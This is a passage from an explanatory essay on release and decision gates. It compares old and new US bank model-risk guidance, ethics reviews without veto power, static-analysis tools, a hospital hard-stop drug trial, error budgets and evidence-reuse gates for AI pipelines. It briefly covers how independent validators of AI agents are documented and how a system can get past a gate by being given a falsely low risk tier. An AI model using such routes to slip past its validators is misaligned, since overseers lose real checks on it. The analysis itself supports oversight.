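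To give validation influence, SR 11-7 also called for validators to have explicit authority to take their findings to more senior people, and for risk-control staff to have authority to restrict a model's use. If validation revealed significant deficiencies, the bank was either to leave the model unused until it had resolved them or to use it only under very tight constraints.

The supervisors suggested looking for cases where validation had led a bank to change a model or how it was used. Any organisation can apply this test. If validation has never changed a release, either the developers are exceptionally good or the validation team has no influence.

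### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. They kept effective challenge but described it differently, and relaxed much of what surrounded it:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What effective challenge requires | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence, and the standing and influence to effect change |
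| Organisational structure | Separate reporting lines can support independence | Quality depends on the rigour of the review rather than on structure |
| Use before validation | Allowed if validation is not feasible, for example for lack of data, or as a temporary exception | Allowed in certain circumstances, such as an urgent business need |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Out of scope |
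| A bank that does not follow it | Falls short of supervisors' expectations | Faces no supervisory criticism for that alone |

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. The 2011 text already described independence as "not an end in itself" and said that supervisors should judge it by actions and outcomes. It also allowed some use before validation, but suggested controls on these temporary exceptions, such as a timeline for completing validation. For urgent cases, the 2026 text suggests limits on use or closer monitoring but mentions no deadline. An urgent business need is easier to claim than a lack of data, because the bank decides what is urgent.

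The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. They also narrowed the definition of a model to complex methods, which excludes simple arithmetic and most fixed rules. The lender's credit model would still count as a model, but its income check would not, because it compares two figures.

The case for flexibility is partly about cost. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance, reports that the old guidance had led banks to spend heavily on validation cycles, documentation and organisational structures. Industry feedback and OCC comments suggested that it had come to be applied more prescriptively than its drafters intended, especially at small local banks. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year. Reviewing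 minor spreadsheets leaves validators less time for more important models, such as the one that prices most of a bank's loans.

An organisation's structure is also a poor guide to whether anyone challenges a model, since a separate department can approve everything it receives. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that Enron had a risk committee. It criticises the new guidance but accepts that applying the old rules rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment.

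The main objection in the American Banker piece is that the regulators removed a framework for AI agents without replacing it. SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and an independent validator. When agents pass work to one another, a mistake by the first can spread to the rest, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the result. American Banker expects examiners to keep asking banks how they test such systems. The agencies say a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on AI that the guidance doesn't cover, and Orrick notes that the agencies planned to ask banks how they use AI.

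A further objection follows from the stopping rule. The prospect of criticism from a supervisor gave managers a personal reason to listen to their validators, which in effect raised s. Without that prospect, a manager has less to lose by ignoring a finding, while the loss from the fault stays the same. Outsiders also find it harder to verify that a review was rigorous than to see who the validator reports to, and even a rigorous report has no effect if nobody acts on it.

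The new approach seems reasonable for models whose errors soon cost the bank itself money, because managers will want to know about them. It is riskier when the losses fall on borrowers or appear years later.

### Can a check work without the right to stop?

The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed found product teams generally agreeable but had no authority to require changes before a launch. They had to find allies, avoid taking up too much of engineers' time, and present ethical problems as matters of product quality. The results depended heavily on who was on the product team. One former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would support the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

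A product team could also avoid the check. A director at a large technology company told the researchers that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racial bias in its algorithms.

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng and Balayn (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners from a six-year period. They found that practitioners still faced uneven organisational support, limited training and a lack of methods suited to their daily work.

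Facebook's experience shows that an advisory check can still have a large effect. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes Infer, a program that examines code for faults without running it. At first the team ran Infer every night on all the code of the company's Android app. They went through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers they thought best able to fix them. The developers acted on almost none of these issues.

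The team then had Infer examine each change when a developer submitted it for review and post its findings as comments on the code. Developers fixed more than 70% of the issues reported this way. Facebook had given a rate of around 80% when it made the program public. Both arrangements used the same analysis and had the same share of false alarms, which the team believed was below 20%.

The stopping rule suggests why advice was enough here. A developer who already has the code open may need only a few minutes to fix a possible crash, so even a modest chance of a real fault makes the fix worthwhile. The ethics staff, however, were often asking for a delayed launch or a less profitable product, and a right to stop matters most when the person deciding has a lot to lose from stopping.

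People sometimes stop a release without the authority to do so. An engineer in the study by Widder and colleagues refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software because he thought it would endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him, and management reconsidered whether the update was necessary. But a refusal works only if the organisation can't easily replace the person. When another engineer turned down a contract over an ethical concern, the company hired someone else.

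### Who has to prove the case?

A finding has less effect when releases go ahead unless somebody proves they are dangerous. Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a large company that made its money from user engagement. His team studied whether the company should add friction to its products to make them more responsible. To persuade anyone, the team had to show that the company would lose more money without the friction than with it. He never saw evidence that strong during his internship, and the company continued by default to put engagement first.

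If the lender required 95% certainty before it held a version, it would release versions even when the chance that a finding was right was well above the break-even point of 15%. At a 50% chance, it would accept an expected $200,000 in bad loans to avoid a $60,000 delay. OpenAI faced a similar choice over GPT-4o, when it trusted good test results over its testers' unease. If the lender instead held a version until someone disproved every finding, it would spend $60,000 on a finding with a 5% chance of being right, to avoid an expected loss of $20,000.

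The default matters most when there is no agreed criterion. When given tools for measuring fairness, some engineers asked whether they had to reach 80% or 85%, and the ethics staff often had no answer. Without a threshold, nobody could say that the product had failed.

A blank assessment can also count as approval. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation with a well-structured process for responsible AI (RAI) and a team that actively coached other staff, most of whom still ignored the assessment templates. A data scientist whom the researchers asked about possible concerns with a project immediately said there were none. If a project can continue with a blank template, the template works like a fail-open gate, and good coaching can't make up for that.

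### Findings that arrive too late

Stopping usually becomes more expensive as a project advances. Suppose the finding about drivers again has a 30% chance of being right, and a real fault would cost the lender $400,000:

| When the finding arrives | Cost of acting on it | Break-even probability | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| During design | $5,000 | 1.25% | act |
| After training the model | $60,000 | 15% | act |
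| After announcing the launch to brokers | $240,000 | 60% | release |

In the last row, the head of lending would be right to overrule the validators, because the expected loss is only $120,000. But the lender is at fault for scheduling validation so late. Only future costs belong in this comparison. If the lender has already spent $1 million on the new version, that money is gone whether it releases the version or not.

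Ali and colleagues found that product teams often consulted ethics staff at the end of development, for example after training a model but before deploying it. Ethics staff then had to rush to correct problems before the deadline, if they could still be corrected. Consultations during design went better because suggestions could still shape the product. Several interviewees thought that leaders should make early review mandatory.

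Infer provides stronger evidence that timing matters. Facebook's developers gave two reasons why reports from a nightly list and comments during review had different effects. A nightly report interrupted other work, so developers had to stop, recall how the reported code worked and then return to what they had been doing. The issue might also be unrelated to their current work or to any code they had written. A comment during review reached someone who was already thinking about the code and had probably introduced the fault.

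Chance is very unlikely to explain the result. If developers had been willing to fix 70% of listed issues, and decided on each independently, the probability of their fixing at most two out of 20 would be less than one in a million. But the nightly list could include old faults in code that had run for months without obvious trouble, while the comments normally covered only new ones. Developers may reasonably have cared less about the old faults, so part of the improvement may come from the kind of issue rather than the timing.

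A slow check can also lose its effect for this reason. Facebook aimed for Infer to finish within 15 to 20 minutes, and Distefano and colleagues warn that its comments might come too late if it takes an hour or more.

### No owner and no deadline

Naming an owner is not enough to get a finding fixed. Each issue on Infer's nightly list had a named developer, but almost none were fixed. Knight Capital had not assigned its 97 emails to anyone, but assigning them to a technician busy with the new installation might not have helped much.

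Findings seem more likely to lead to action when dealing with them is part of the owner's job. Facebook's second program, Zoncolan, looks for security flaws and sends its reports on new code to the security engineer on call, who comments on the change when necessary. Security specialists also search its results for older flaws. More than 80% of its reports led to action. The comparison with Infer's nightly list is imperfect, since a security flaw may be more urgent than a possible crash.

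Ownership can also disappear when a company reorganises. The intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had three different bosses in three months, and couldn't access knowledge that might have stopped him from repeating earlier projects. American Banker recommends that a named person, rather than a committee, be accountable for each AI agent. The organisation would also need a rule for who takes over when that person leaves.

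If a finding has no deadline, its owner can postpone it indefinitely without rejecting it. Little's law gives a quick way to detect this. If the lender's validators record ten findings a month and 60 are open on average, findings stay open for six months on average. If the lender replaces its credit model every four months, a typical finding will still be open when the version it concerns is replaced.

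A deadline also needs a consequence, which JPMorgan's risk limits lacked. The lender could automatically restrict the model when a finding is overdue, for instance by sending all applications from drivers to a human reviewer until someone resolves the finding.

### When accepting a risk costs nothing

In many organisations, a manager can close a finding by signing a statement that she accepts the risk. This is useful when a delay would cost more than the expected loss. But if she only has to sign and the acceptance never expires, accepting a risk will nearly always be easier than fixing the fault.

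Suppose a finding has a 10% chance of being right, and a real fault would cost the lender $100,000 for every month the version stays in use. The expected loss is $10,000 a month, while fixing the fault would cost $60,000. Accepting the risk is cheaper if the lender will replace the version within six months. If the version is still in use after two years, the expected loss is $240,000, unless someone noticed the fault sooner. The manager's decision to accept the risk may have been sensible when she made it, but nobody was required to review it.

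The lender could let the manager's acceptance of the risk expire after three months, so that she would have to fix the fault or justify the risk again with newer evidence. Similarly, under SR 11-7, risk-control staff could grant only temporary exceptions to the usual validation. The manager might still renew her acceptance without much thought, so it would help if someone more senior had to sign the renewal.

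The lender could also charge the expected loss to the department that accepts the risk. For the earlier finding, accepting the risk would take $120,000 from the head of lending's budget, compared with $60,000 for a delay. This would align her interests with the lender's, even if her bonus still depended on this quarter's loans. Someone outside her department would have to estimate the probability and the loss, because she would gain from a low estimate.

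Neither remedy does much for people outside the organisation. The insurance client in effect accepted a risk on behalf of homeowners, who had no say. A charge based only on the client's losses would have left out the homeowners' losses.

### A validator who reports to the person checked

A validator whose pay depends on the developer's manager may choose not to record a finding. The organisation's figures will then show few findings and few overrides, just as they would if its systems were excellent.

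The engineer in the insurance case faced this pressure. After he spoke up, his manager reprimanded him and threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work, and he resigned. But he also reported a possible fault in software that simulated lifting cranes, and his colleagues welcomed that report because there had been several high-profile crane accidents. They investigated thoroughly and traced the problem to a data-entry error. A reporting line seems to matter less when the manager wants to find the fault.

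These accounts can't show how common either reaction is. Widder and colleagues recruited people who had ethical concerns, so engineers whose managers had quietly fixed the problem may have been less likely to respond. Their participants were also mostly raising concerns about their own projects rather than working as validators.

A separate team doesn't solve the problem by itself. Some of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed belonged to dedicated teams but still lacked authority. One had started his company's work on AI ethics and left because he expected to be the one who had to tell teams to cancel a launch, with no protection if he did. Ali and colleagues found that this risk often fell hardest on people from marginalised backgrounds.

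For AI agents, outsiders usually can't tell how independent the validator is. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and most of the rest were technical or policy documents. Only four clearly showed an independent validator. To qualify, a document had to show that the checker was separate from the part of the system that acts, or used meaningfully different evidence. Asking the same model again did not automatically count. This is how the documents compared on three points:

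| | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent validator | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |

The last two categories each exclude one document to which the question did not apply. The count covers only what the documents report, and the systems may have controls that their developers did not describe. Many of the papers were about something else, such as how well an agent performs a task. Only one person did the main coding. The researchers chose documents with enough technical detail to examine, so the figures are not an estimate for agents in general.

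Shi and DiFranzo also point out that an independent validator may lack the authority to stop anything. They recommend that developers state who or what validates an agent's work, what evidence the validator receives, how that evidence differs from the agent's own, and what happens when a check fails. A bank could ask a supplier the same questions before buying an agent, since SR 26-2 does not cover such systems.

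## Does the power to block solve the problem, and what does it cost?

The power to block can change decisions that advice does not, but it also delays correct decisions. The best evidence on both effects comes from a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals. It began in August 2006 and ended early because some patients did not get their medicine in time.

### A block on a dangerous pair of drugs

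Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some kept prescribing both.

In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe their team's test of the stronger check. The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, 95% of them resident physicians (doctors in training), to two groups. In one group, the ordering software refused the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could override this "nearly hard stop" by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the other group, pharmacists continued to phone clinicians,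 and the researchers counted the orders that would have triggered the block.

The desired response was that the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes:

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with at least one alert | 55 | 45 |
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Desired response | 57.2% | 13.5% |

Strom and Schinnar write that the block made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the drop in the odds. The share of alerts followed by a reorder fell by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. This is still a large effect, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

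The university's ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to withhold the block from the comparison group. After six months it stopped the trial because four patients in the group with the block had received a drug late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. Strom and Schinnar report that the patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

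The trial covered 8,826 prescriptions, but the block affected only 52 patients, and four of them, about one in 13, had treatment delayed or missed. The wording of the message may have contributed. It offered an exception to clinicians who urgently needed to order the antibiotic, but told those ordering warfarin to discontinue the antibiotic first.

The trial can't show whether patients were better off overall, because the researchers measured reorders and not bleeding. If a patient needed both drugs but the clinician didn't reorder for ten minutes, the researchers counted that as a success. The block also seemed to become less effective over time. The desired response was most common in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

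### Would a firmer warning have been enough?

The same research group tested a milder alert, which clinicians had to answer. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) compared it with a commercial alert that clinicians could leave unanswered. Both warned against combining warfarin with a common class of painkillers. The milder alert was not effective, according to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The two trials involved different drugs and comparison groups, so they don't isolate the effect of blocking, but they do suggest that making someone click on an answer adds little by itself.

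A hard stop worked even better where clinicians could easily satisfy it. AHRQ cites a study of software that would not let clinicians start chemotherapy until they had screened the patient for hepatitis B, which the treatment can reactivate. The screening rate was 99.3% with the stop and 40.2% without it, and fewer patients had severe flare-ups of liver disease with the stop. The study was not randomised, but such a large difference is hard to dismiss. Clinicians could satisfy this stop by ordering a blood test and then carry on, whereas under the Philadelphia stop they had to give up a treatment.

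*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the research on hard stops, including those that only a third party can lift. TechTarget quotes the review's finding that one study attributed clinicians' acceptance of hard stops to how rarely the stops appeared. Strom, quoted in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, also says hard stops "should be used extremely judiciously", for example when a doctor prescribes a pregnant woman the acne drug isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects.

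Evidence on prescribing alerts in general is plentiful but weak. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. The benefit appeared in 50 of 56 non-randomised studies but only 8 of 13 randomised trials, which suggests that weaker designs exaggerated it. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the alerts interrupted the clinician without necessarily blocking anything, so the review is better evidence on warnings than on vetoes.

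### How often clinicians are right to override

If clinicians were usually wrong to override alerts, hospitals could turn most warnings into hard stops. Poly, Islam and colleagues, in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. In studies that also judged the overrides, expert reviewers considered between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. The answer depended heavily on the type of alert:

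| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |

A hard stop for every allergy alert would mostly block clinicians who were right to override the alert. For drug interaction alerts, the share of appropriate overrides varies so widely that a hospital would need to check its own overrides before deciding whether to use hard stops. Still, all five studies that looked for harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

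Blocking on every alert can cause many needless interruptions. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts physicians frequently overrode. Only 28 of the alerts were clinically relevant, so hard stops would have produced nearly 13 needless interruptions for each useful one. This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose drugs whose alerts they expected to be poor, and alerts for other drugs are probably better. But managers are most tempted to turn warnings into hard stops when people often override them.

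### What carries over from hospitals

In other pipelines, a block probably also affects even people who have learned to ignore advice, as Citigroup's hard limits did, and harms some of the people whose cases it wrongly stops. The size of either effect could be very different, though. A day's delay may lead to a stroke in a patient who needs warfarin but only inconvenience someone applying for a car loan.

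An automated pipeline also has no equivalent of the clinician in Philadelphia, who knew the patient, saw the block immediately, and could phone the pharmacy. If the lender's income check holds an application at midnight, nobody may know that the applicant needs the car for a new job on Monday. The lender would need to assign someone to review held applications, with enough capacity to prevent a queue.

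The trial is a poorer guide to release gates at AI companies. The clinicians were mostly junior doctors who could not change the ordering software, but an executive who wants to launch a model may be able to rewrite the policy, replace the safety staff or move the deadline. The strength of a formal veto over such a person depends on the rules that protect it, which an experiment with junior staff can't test.

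### How people get around a strong gate

Emergency exemptions may become routine. If normal validation takes three weeks and the emergency route takes two days, a manager saves almost three weeks by calling her release urgent. The Philadelphia trial provides some evidence against this worry, because clinicians used the pneumonia exemption only seven times. However, the trial lasted just six months, and clinicians reordered the drug after 83 of the 194 alerts, so most reorders were made without the exemption. It is plausible that release gates have this problem, but this remains conjecture. A lender could watch for it by tracking the share of releases that use the emergency route. If that share rose from 2% to 30% in a year, the most likely explanation would be a change in what people call an emergency.

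There is better evidence that work moves around a slow gate. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, more code changes went without human review as the volume grew, though the records can't prove that slow reviews were the reason. People may also change the work to avoid review. If the lender sent loans above $20,000 to a human reviewer, a broker could split a $30,000 loan into two of $15,000. This example is conjecture, but the remedy is simple. The gate should apply the $20,000 limit to the total of a borrower's recent applications.

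A veto may also change what validators write down. Suppose a validator thinks there is a 30% chance that the credit model has a serious fault. If findings are advisory, she can record this concern with little consequence. If every recorded finding stops the release, she may wait until she is sure, and a fault worth investigating would then go unrecorded. Developers also have more reason to dispute the criteria when a failure stops their release. Both effects are conjecture. The closest documented case is JPMorgan, which changed its risk model while repeatedly breaching its risk limits, although those limits did not block trades.

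Softening a gate's criteria is sometimes the right result. AHRQ cites two studies in which hospitals removed or changed inappropriate allergy alerts for a family of antibiotics. Prescribing became safer and severe allergic reactions did not increase, though AHRQ rates the evidence on allergy alerts as very weak. It also describes eight studies of how hospitals choose and adjust their alerts, all of which involved a committee. Four of them examined data on how often alerts appeared and clinicians overrode them. There are too few studies to show which procedure works best, but a committee with override data can at least tell whether an alert is bad or just inconvenient.

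### Matching the check to the risk

The simplest way to reduce delay while keeping the power to block is to save the slow checks for decisions that can do the most damage. The lender could put each application in a risk tier, run automatic checks on all of them, and hold only the riskiest tier for human review. If 90 applications arrive every hour and each review takes ten minutes, the lender needs at least 15 people to review them all. If only a tenth of the applications are in the riskiest tier, two reviewers are enough.

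Better information can also make the check more selective. AHRQ describes a study that ran two commercial alert programs on the same patients' records. The program that tailored its alerts to each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and detected more of the real problems, so choosing it would not have meant trading safety for speed.

Risk tiers create a new weakness because people can try to avoid a check by claiming that the risk is low. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, tested this by submitting a system from the highest of three tiers as if it belonged to the lowest. Two common gate designs released it. Their own gate held it because it treats the risk classification as a mandatory check with its own signed evidence, which must match how the system will be used.

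### Checking a random sample

The lender can let most low-risk loans through and have someone check a random sample afterwards. If reviewers examine 300 loans and find no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% they would find none only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The selection has to be random, and staff must not know in advance which loans reviewers will choose.

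Sampling lets most faulty loans through, so it works as a block only if the lender decides in advance what will happen when the sample contains too many faults. For example, three faults in 300 loans could automatically send every loan through the full check until someone finds the cause. This works much better for errors the lender can correct later, such as a wrong interest rate, than for irreversible ones.

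### Releasing to a few people first

A limited release tests a new version on real cases while keeping most people on the old one. Suppose the lender decides 1,000 applications a day, and a new version of its credit model gives no reason in 5% of cases. The lender first sends 2% of applications, or 20 a day, to the new version. A monitoring program checks every result and automatically returns all applications to the old version if it finds a missing reason. If it finds nothing for a week, the lender raises the share to 10%, then 50%, then 100%.

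The chance that the monitor sees at least one fault in n applications is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a fault rate f of 5%, 60 applications give a 95% chance of detection. The lender's test reaches that number in three days. If the monitor did not stop the test during that time, about three applicants would receive a faulty decision, compared with about 150 under a full release.

This works only if faults appear quickly and the lender can undo their effects. A monitor can't detect within a week that the model underestimates defaults. Returning to the old version doesn't recover money already paid out, and an AI developer can't roll back a model whose files people have downloaded. If a fault could do great harm the first time it occurs, even a release to 2% of users may be too risky.

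### Halting releases when an error budget runs out

Google's reliability engineers, who keep its online services running, use a rule called an error budget. They agree on a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over four weeks. The remaining 0.1% is the budget, so a service that receives 10 million requests in that time is allowed 10,000 failures. Developers can release new versions as long as some of the budget is left. When it runs out, releases stop until the service is back within its target, except for security fixes and fixes for the most urgent problems.

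The lender could apply the same rule to decisions that arrive late or without a reason. With 30,000 applications a month and a 99.9% target, it would tolerate 30 such failures a month. If a new version caused all 30 in its first week, the lender would halt other releases for the rest of the month. Nobody would have to argue over a particular finding, because the head of lending would have accepted the rule before she had a launch to protect. Her developers would also have a reason to test thoroughly, because carelessness would halt their own releases.

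An error budget counts failures that have already reached users, so it can't replace a test for a fault that must never happen. The count also depends on who makes it, since a team close to its limit has an incentive to classify a failure as something else. Google supports the method mainly with reasoning and its own practice, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar teams with and without a budget.

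### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can also review a range of future changes at once. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a device. The plan describes the changes the company intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Any other significant change still needs the usual review.

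The lender's validators could do the same for routine retraining. They might let the developers retrain the credit model on newer loans every quarter, as long as the inputs stay the same and the error on a protected test set does not rise by more than half a percentage point. A new input, such as data from the applicant's phone, would need full validation.

If the developers apply that limit by comparing each version with the previous one, six retrainings could each add half a point of error and leave the model three points worse without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the validators originally approved prevents this. The plan also needs an end date, because the mix of applicants may change. Advance approval clearly removes some waiting, but the reasoning alone can't establish that it keeps patients or borrowers as safe as separate reviews would.

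### Reusing earlier test results

Much of the work at a release gate repeats tests whose inputs have not changed. If developers only correct a spelling mistake in the instructions for the credit model, validators gain nothing by testing its predictions again. But they need to be sure that the old result still describes the version they are about to release. The gate that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built works as follows:

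1. Each check produces a signed record of its result, with digital fingerprints of the data, code and settings that the check is supposed to depend on.
2. After a change, a planning program selects the checks that need to run again.
3. The gate ignores the planner's decision and works out for itself which checks are mandatory.
4. For each one, it looks for a passing record with an authorised signature, matching fingerprints, the right intended use and a date within the allowed age.
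5. If any record is missing or invalid, the gate holds the release.

This is a fail-closed design, so a mistake by the planner can cause extra work or a delay but can't release an unchecked system. The gate verified nine records in less than half a millisecond. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested it against nine manipulations, including edited results, expired evidence and a developer who signed off her own work. It stopped eight. A gate that checked only for signed, passing records under the current policy stopped three, and one that relied on the planner stopped one.

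All three gates missed the ninth problem. Someone had changed the definition of the groups of people that a fairness test compared, but the test's list of dependencies did not include that definition, so the old result still looked valid.

To find out how common such omissions are, the researchers collected 714 public AI pipelines in October 2026 and replayed 38,083 saved changes to them. The pipelines used Data Version Control, a free tool that reruns a step only if something on the step's declared list has changed. The researchers treated each step as if it were a check and compared several rules for deciding what to rerun:

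| What triggers a rerun | Steps rerun | Changes with an outdated result | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change at all | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A change to a declared item | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| The same, or a change to imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| The same, or a change to the software environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| A change to a declared item, or everything if an undeclared file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

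Reusing results according to the declared lists avoided more than 83% of the work, but about one change in 30 left an outdated result in place. This happened at least once in 31% of the pipelines. It affected model evaluation steps the most, and release gates rely on those results. Having the planner automatically add all the code that a step imports prevented most of these errors with very little extra work.

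The fall to 0.4% is partly a result of the method, because the researchers identified outdated results by tracing imported code and named settings files, and the improved rule traces the same imports. Neither method detects a file whose name the program computes while running, so the real rates are probably higher. However, many outdated results do no harm. In a sample of 40 cases, the researchers confirmed a missing dependency in 36, but only 14 of the changes seemed likely to alter the result. This suggests that about 1.2% of all changes left a result that was probably wrong.

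The researchers also tried to rerun 40 flagged steps to see whether the output changed. Only three reruns gave usable comparisons, and the output differed in one of them. The savings are uncertain too, because the researchers counted steps rather than hours, and one training run may take longer than a hundred small checks.

One of the pipelines estimates home values for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 a developer corrected one line in the program that calculates how fair the valuations are. The pipeline's list did not include that program, so the tool would have kept the old fairness figures. Of the 264 changes made before the maintainers added the missing programs to the list in August 2024, 83 would have left something outdated, compared with none of the next 141.

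Random reruns help detect missing dependencies but are less effective at preventing outdated results. If validators rerun a share ρ of reused checks, a missing dependency that affects n releases goes undetected with probability (1 − ρ)ⁿ, assuming that any rerun would reveal it. For a 10% share and 20 releases, this probability is 12%. In the replay, rerunning 10% of the reused steps and repairing each omission separately reduced the number of changes with outdated results by only 22%, because developers kept adding new files. Switching to automatic tracing after the first discovery reduced the number by 55%, and tracing from the start reduced it by 87%.

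### Making an override visible

An organisation can take a middle course between advice and an absolute veto by allowing overrides but making them harder to give and easier to trace. The lender could treat an override like an accepted risk, with a written reason and a three-month limit. It could also require the head of lending to sign each one herself and send the board a copy the same day. An override that nobody more senior renewed in time would fail closed, meaning that the pipeline would automatically return to the old, safer version of the credit model.

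The Philadelphia trial tested one part of this arrangement, the requirement to involve a second person. Except under the pneumonia exemption, a clinician who wanted to go ahead had to phone a pharmacist, and the block still had a strong effect. The result supports this requirement, though the trial can't separate the effect of the phone call from that of the block.

Requiring written reasons for overrides has a weaker record. At the Jeddah hospital described in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, clinicians must give a reason to override the most severe alerts. Such reasons easily become standard phrases. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at another Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts in 2020. The most common reason,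 at 33%, was "Will Monitor as Recommended".

That reason is a promise, and the record of the override doesn't show whether the physician kept it. Some do follow up. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a physician may override an alert but later respond to it by stopping one of the drugs or ordering a heart test. A better system would schedule a check on the promise. If a physician promised to monitor the patient's blood, the software could look for a blood test two days later and alert the physician if there was none. The head of lending's promise could be checked the same way, with a monthly report on defaults among the drivers she said she would watch.

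Notifying a board of overrides works much better for release gates than for decision gates. The 6,551 overrides in Alanazi and colleagues' study come to about 18 a day, and no board would read them all. A lender that releases six versions of its model a year might send its board two or three notices, and the board could give each one proper attention. A regulator couldn't read every notice either, and would need to receive only those for overrides above an agreed level of possible harm. An outside audit, such as Illinois will require of AI developers, could verify that the company had sent the required notices.

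The case for expiry dates and for notifying a board or regulator rests on argument rather than evidence. Both should make a careless override riskier for the person who signs it, but they could also become routine paperwork. The lender could test some of these rules at its decision gate by randomly assigning staff to different kinds of override, then comparing how many faulty loans each kind let through and how many sound ones it delayed. A release gate handles too few versions for such a trial, so useful evidence would have to come from the combined records of many companies, including overrides that turned out to be right.
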